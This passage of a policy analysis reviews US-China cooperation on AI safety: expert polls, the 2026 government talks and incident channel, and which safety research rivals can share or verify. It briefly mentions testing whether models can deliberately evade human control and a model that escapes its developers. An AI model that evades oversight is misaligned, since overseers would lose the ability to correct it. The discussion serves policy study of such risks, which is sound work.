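| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and other groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
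| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on subjects where the countries need each other least, such as telling users more about AI products, which either government can require of its own companies. Dangerous capabilities matter more for a dialogue, because a model built in one country can help an attacker in another, but the documents only partly overlapped on them. American documents addressed how much a model would add to a would-be attacker's abilities. CAICT's tests put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. A Chinese draft standard mentioned AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

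Much of the evidence is also dated. The American side relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the researchers acknowledge Trump rescinded after they had finished their analysis. On the Chinese side, CAICT has since broadened its benchmark to include dangerous misuse. The ratings also depended on judgement. Two authors classified each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, without formally measuring how often they had agreed. The lead author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, so he had an interest in finding subjects worth discussing.

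Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 on how much each mattered for reducing serious risks and on how likely government talks were to make meaningful progress on it.

Both groups broadly thought cooperation would be valuable, but they differed on whether it was feasible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk. The other was using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the problems more urgent. When Kimmel combined the two scores, four topics came out ahead:

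- the risk that AI models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The poll is too small to support a ranking. In a group of six, one person changing a rating from 2 to 5 moves the average by half a point. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals. People who give their time to unofficial dialogues probably already believe in talking, while former officials remember talks that failed. No Chinese officials took part, although any agreement would need their consent. The poll is also not fully independent of the earlier study, since Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues.

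Other sources support his finding about non-state actors. Edelman and Xiao both name them as a shared concern, and the Asia Society drew a similar conclusion from the Shanghai conference. But governments that share this concern could still disagree about the remedy, because keeping powerful models away from terrorists could mean restricting open-weight models, a Chinese strength. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restrictions on open-source models and scientific exchange.

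### The government talks of 2026

Official talks resumed after a gap of two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, however, concluded that AI had received only "a light touch".

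The talks began about two months later than Bessent had forecast. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), although officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI two years before.

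At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary was meant to address such differences in terminology.

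Unofficial experts had asked for such a channel. Xiao had recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents in May, as had Cai. But Bessent said the American side proposed the channel, and that same week, at the UN Security Council, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for incident reporting between countries. Because so many people asked for much the same thing, the channel is weak evidence that any one of them had influence.

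Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Kimmel gave a reason to worry that calls might go unanswered. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

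Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported him saying that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but it is vaguer, and AsiaOne's account rests on what Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC. The remarks AsiaOne reported did not mention exchanging testing methods.

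The summit was a small test of two opposing views on whether AI talks should be accompanied by pressure on China. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS argues that IDAIS and the Track II talks have already covered many of the technical questions, so the main obstacle is political. It says official talks need a minimum of mutual trust and asks that nobody impose new sanctions or technology restrictions beforehand. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety and wants a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

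Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres. The meeting still went ahead, which gives McGuire's argument some support, but his larger claim that pressure will change Beijing's position on safety remains untested. The essay's condition may matter more for technical exchanges, where each side would have to show the other how it tests its models.

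Such exchanges would also need people with the right skills and authority, whom the Asia Society briefing argues both governments lack. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has the most experience of testing frontier models, but companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Its new head lost his job after four days in April 2026. In China, the internet regulator has legal power over AI services, but much of the expertise is in bodies such as Shanghai AI Lab. The foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the security services or the industrial planners.

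On this view, a summit can create a channel, but the channel will produce little unless agencies on both sides can carry out what the leaders approve. This fits the record so far. Leaders didn't need to test any models to declare that humans will control nuclear weapons, but shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities would require laboratories and officials able to enforce test results.

The briefing is less convincing when it attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to a shortage of technical staff, because a new American administration with different priorities had also taken office. When Trump and Xi wanted talks in 2026, they got them, even though the shortage remained by the Asia Society's own account. The governments seem to meet when their leaders want to, and the shortage seems to limit what they can agree on.

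Track II experts could supply the technical knowledge that an official channel will need. The Asia Society considers Yao, Zeng Yi and others in the Chinese safety community the most likely source, but adds that American officials have not engaged seriously with them. It suggests watching whether Beijing puts Zeng on its negotiating team. His appointment would be more direct evidence that the scientists' meetings can influence government than any of their joint statements.

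## What can be shared or checked without trust

Even if the right people met, each side would have to decide what safety knowledge to share, because some of it could strengthen a rival's AI or expose military and commercial secrets. Analysts in Washington and Oxford have tried to identify what carries little of this risk, and what each country could check without trusting the other.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

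In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries stood to gain from fewer accidents. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this exchange as a precedent for AI. It argues that earlier contact between experts helped the exchange succeed, and that a lack of contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. It concludes that American experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts now, even if they reach no specific agreement.

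RAND returned to the idea in May 2026 with *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security*. According to a Society Speaks discussion page of the same name (2026), the paper's premise is that keeping options open for future engagement with China serves American interests.

The comparison with nuclear locks has a weakness. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Many AI safety methods, however, are changes to the model itself, so explaining one can reveal part of how to build a better model.

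### How safety research can strengthen AI

A capability externality is a gain in what AI can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. RAND describes three ways it can happen:

- Some methods serve both purposes directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that score better. Developers can use this to teach a model respect for freedom and equality, or Communist Party ideology.
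- Developers can repurpose a safety tool. They can use a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks to train it to help with them.
- Safety research can yield insights that later improve AI. Attempts to explain the inner workings of models have, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example of the last kind. Research meant to make models easier to understand seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

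RAND adds that even an advance that improves only safety could backfire, because an army is more likely to use a model it can control. If the model is somewhat safer but still unreliable, using it could start a crisis. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had locks to prevent their unauthorized use.

These examples show that safety work can strengthen AI, but they don't show by how much. Feedback training is public knowledge, and developers in both countries already use it, so the concern applies mainly to unpublished methods. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods on their own, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter.

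That reply has some merit. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that Chinese systems were roughly 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier over the previous two years, so a few months could be much of the lead. But Remler also thinks Chinese developers have kept up partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. A carefully limited discussion of safety would probably give away much less than those outputs do.

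RAND's safer alternative is to discuss non-technical subjects, such as procedures for managing risk, red lines and how to run a safety institute. RAND also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. The commentary, published just before CnAISDA's launch, argued that the lack of an official Chinese institute need not prevent contact, since several Chinese organisations already did similar work.

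### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues made a finer distinction than the one between technical and non-technical subjects. They asked whether joint work would advance AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They then applied these questions to four areas of work:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
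|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: shared procedures and definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

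They concluded that verification and protocols suit cooperation between rivals best, but the differences are small. Evaluations are rated half a step worse than verification on three of the four risks and the same on the fourth, and no area is rated above moderate risk. The ratings rest on their judgement, and they did not set out to compare benefits, so the paper cannot show that rivals should prefer verification to evaluations. They also say that rivals need not avoid the riskier areas.

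Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know, so each side may learn little from them. They can also become political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to advance their own interests.

### Why rivals might build verification tools together

A verification mechanism is a technical procedure that lets one party check another's claim about an AI system, its training or its hardware. If a developer claims to have trained a model on a certain dataset, the procedure should confirm or refute that claim without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory carrying only certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

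If one country built such a tool alone, the other might suspect that it spied on users or favoured its maker. If engineers from both countries worked on it, they would have better reason to believe its results. Bucknall and colleagues recommend cooperating as far down the chain of hardware and software as possible, because a reading can be trusted only as much as the parts that produce it. Joint work would also help the tool run on both countries' equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear activity, which helped them make progress on arms control.

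However, one partner could secretly build in a flaw, or backdoor, that makes the tool report compliance even when that partner is breaking the agreement. This could be worse than having no tool, because the other side would rely on a false result. The paper proposes developing the tools in the open, with public code and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

Openness protects software better than hardware, because a published chip design does not prove that a factory followed it or that nobody altered the chip afterwards. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge the danger of tampering and suggest backups such as spot checks on chip shipments. In 2025 they judged that methods for verifying the use of computing hardware were at an early stage and that mathematical proofs of safe behaviour were inadequate for language models. They therefore proposed joint research rather than an agreement that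 either government could enforce immediately.

### Measuring computing power or testing for cyberattacks

Two examples make the four risks easier to understand: checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and sharing a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

Measuring computing power is unlikely to advance AI, because it doesn't show a developer how to use that power better. A cyberattack test is also mainly a measurement, but developers often work to raise their scores on hard tests.

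Sharing a cyberattack test can help a rival more than checking a single figure would. Two countries could agree in advance to check one figure, such as the total computing power used, without revealing anything about how the model works. But a good cyberattack test often comes with techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A rival could use such techniques to make its own model more capable, and use the test to track its progress.

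Cyberattack tests and measurements of computing power can both expose secrets. A realistic cyberattack test may draw on knowledge of how attacks work and where a country's networks are weak. To measure computing power, inspectors may need to enter a data centre, where they could learn about its hardware and security. Remler writes that China seeks access to chips that American export controls ban. If so, counting the chips in a Chinese data centre could reveal violations, which would give China a reason to refuse the count even if it revealed nothing about how China's models work.

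Neither example clearly offers less opportunity for harm. A backdoor could falsify a measurement of computing power. Sharing a list of test questions creates little opportunity for sabotage, but joint testing could give a rival access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues think abuse would be unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

A check on computing power is safer overall but gives the other side less information, because it shows how large a training run was but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Chinese developers have worked hard to get more from limited computing power, so a limit based on size alone could miss a dangerous model.

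### The disagreement over sharing tests

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) is more open to sharing tests. He ranks methods of testing for dangerous new capabilities among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, and mentions tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control.

Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. He proposes sharing only work that improves safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. If technical details seemed too risky to share, officials could discuss general approaches to testing instead.

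The percentages are only an illustration, and there is no agreed way to measure either side of the balance. The rule also fits safeguards better than tests. A safeguard makes a model safer once a developer installs it, while a test helps only if the developer acts on the result, which the other country may not be able to see.

The disagreement arises partly because RAND and Bucknall et al. concentrate on what could go wrong, while Sheehan also considers what each country could gain. The three are closer on shared testing software. Bucknall et al. see little danger in general tools such as the one from Britain's institute, which Shanghai AI Lab has already used.

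As a compromise, Guest and Williams recommend discussing how to govern tests in general, but sharing technical details only for tests of abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight. By that standard, Sheehan's example about human control would be suitable for detailed exchange, but the one about pathogens would not. This seems reasonable, since a rival gains little from a model that escapes its own developers but could use knowledge of pathogens to build a weapon.

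The compromise has a political problem because Chinese officials seem less concerned about loss of control, which the safest tests to share address, than about misuse by criminals and terrorists. Kimmel's respondents also thought misuse was a good subject for talks. The dangers of misuse interest both governments most, but tests for them are the most sensitive to share.

Governments could still compare how they use test results without handing over the tests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed in September 2026 that the two countries set up a working group to share how each side uses testing. It also suggested they define which threats from advanced AI would be serious enough to justify slowing development. Through such talks, each government could learn whether a bad result would delay a model's release in the other country, which matters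 more to it than the exact test questions.

### Exchanges or mutual constraints

Sheehan calls his wider approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information to help both do it better. He thinks each side needs to be confident that the other understands the technology and its dangers, but he considers trust unrealistic and unnecessary. If Chinese officials say that they test for a risk, Americans need not believe them, but detailed discussion would often reveal whether the officials had thought seriously about it.

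That kind of confidence is useful but limited. An expert can understand a danger and have no power to act on it, and Sheehan himself says that understanding does not guarantee action. Unlike conversation, verification would provide evidence of what a country had done.

Sheehan also argues that such exchanges could make the race less dangerous, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst. Guest and Williams are less certain about the effects of countries disclosing how capable their AI is. In one of two formal models they cite, more disclosure increases danger. In the other, it does so only where a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of being first. Both models rely on strong assumptions, and neither result refutes Sheehan, whose argument concerns safeguards. But it is hard to discuss the results of a dangerous-capability test without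 revealing how capable the AI is.

In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take up Sheehan's idea of parallel action. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share methods, with neither side making concessions in return. The countries might discuss red lines or limits on releasing models only after this had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example of parallel action. In their view, each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

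MacCarthy and Schonander's list of subjects is broader than their modest aims suggest. It includes alignment methods and tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests of this kind the most likely to expose secrets, and RAND's first example of dual use, feedback training, is an alignment method. MacCarthy and Schonander do not explain how experts would keep the sensitive parts out of the discussion.

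McGuire wants the talks to lead to restrictions. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that would probably "place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest constraints on American capabilities. These could do more than an exchange of advice, because they would limit what developers build. But a country that limited itself would want proof that its rival had done the same, and McGuire doubts Beijing's good faith, so his goal depends on verification much more than Sheehan's does. Joint research on verification could be useful to both, because it might make limits possible later without committing either government now.

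Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, and McGuire agree that Washington should not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan thinks safety requires sustained effort, which a country making a half-hearted concession would not provide. If relief from export controls is all that Chinese officials want, he writes, the United States should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the talks, but they also oppose using the talks to hold back Chinese AI or discourage open models. Although McGuire supports the controls, he also wants them kept out of the talks.

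This agreement is among Americans, and Chinese negotiators had already linked chips and AI safety at Geneva. Even if Washington leaves chips off the agenda, Beijing can still consider them when deciding how much to share.

### What can be learned without cooperation

Remler argues that China's system of AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but a means of political control. If he is right, methods that make models easier to control could help the Party enforce censorship as well as prevent accidents, which is a reason to doubt international cooperation on AI safety as a whole. His description fits China's content rules well but leaves out some newer work, such as CAICT's broader benchmark.

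None of Remler's six recommendations involves exchanges with China, though he doesn't argue directly against joint safety research. He wants the State Department to share information about Chinese AI with allies every month, and the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

The United States could test many of the best Chinese models without Beijing's help, because their weights are open. American testers can try to break the models' safeguards and publish what they find. This requires no trust and avoids giving China the testing methods. But testers can't learn anything this way about unreleased models or the precautions companies take during development, which are among the things Sheehan hopes to learn from talks.

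China has fewer opportunities to check American models. MacCarthy and Schonander say Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software flaws. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable but kept the strongest version of Mythos for approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander think access to such models is too politically sensitive even to put on the agenda.

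### Chinese conditions

Chinese scholars also want a limited exchange, but on equal terms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. She favours narrow technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and exercises in which the two countries rehearse AI emergencies jointly or in parallel. Her position on testing is closer to Sheehan's than to RAND's.

In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan set out three conditions for cooperation, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. It should be reciprocal, stick to high-risk subjects and remain open to other countries, especially poorer ones. Reciprocity would include exchanges on incident reporting, methods for evaluating models, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). She warned that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment systems that the United States alone had defined. She was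 not speaking for the government, so her conditions reflect debate in China rather than an official negotiating position.

Reciprocity is hard to combine with RAND's caution. If Americans studied China's experience of incident reporting but kept their own technical methods private, Cai could fairly call the exchange one-sided. The same objection applies to protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as the safest area for cooperation. If American officials wrote the rules and invited China to adopt them, China might refuse even if the rules gave away no secrets. Officials from both countries would have to draft the rules together, and under Cai's third condition other countries would also need a say.
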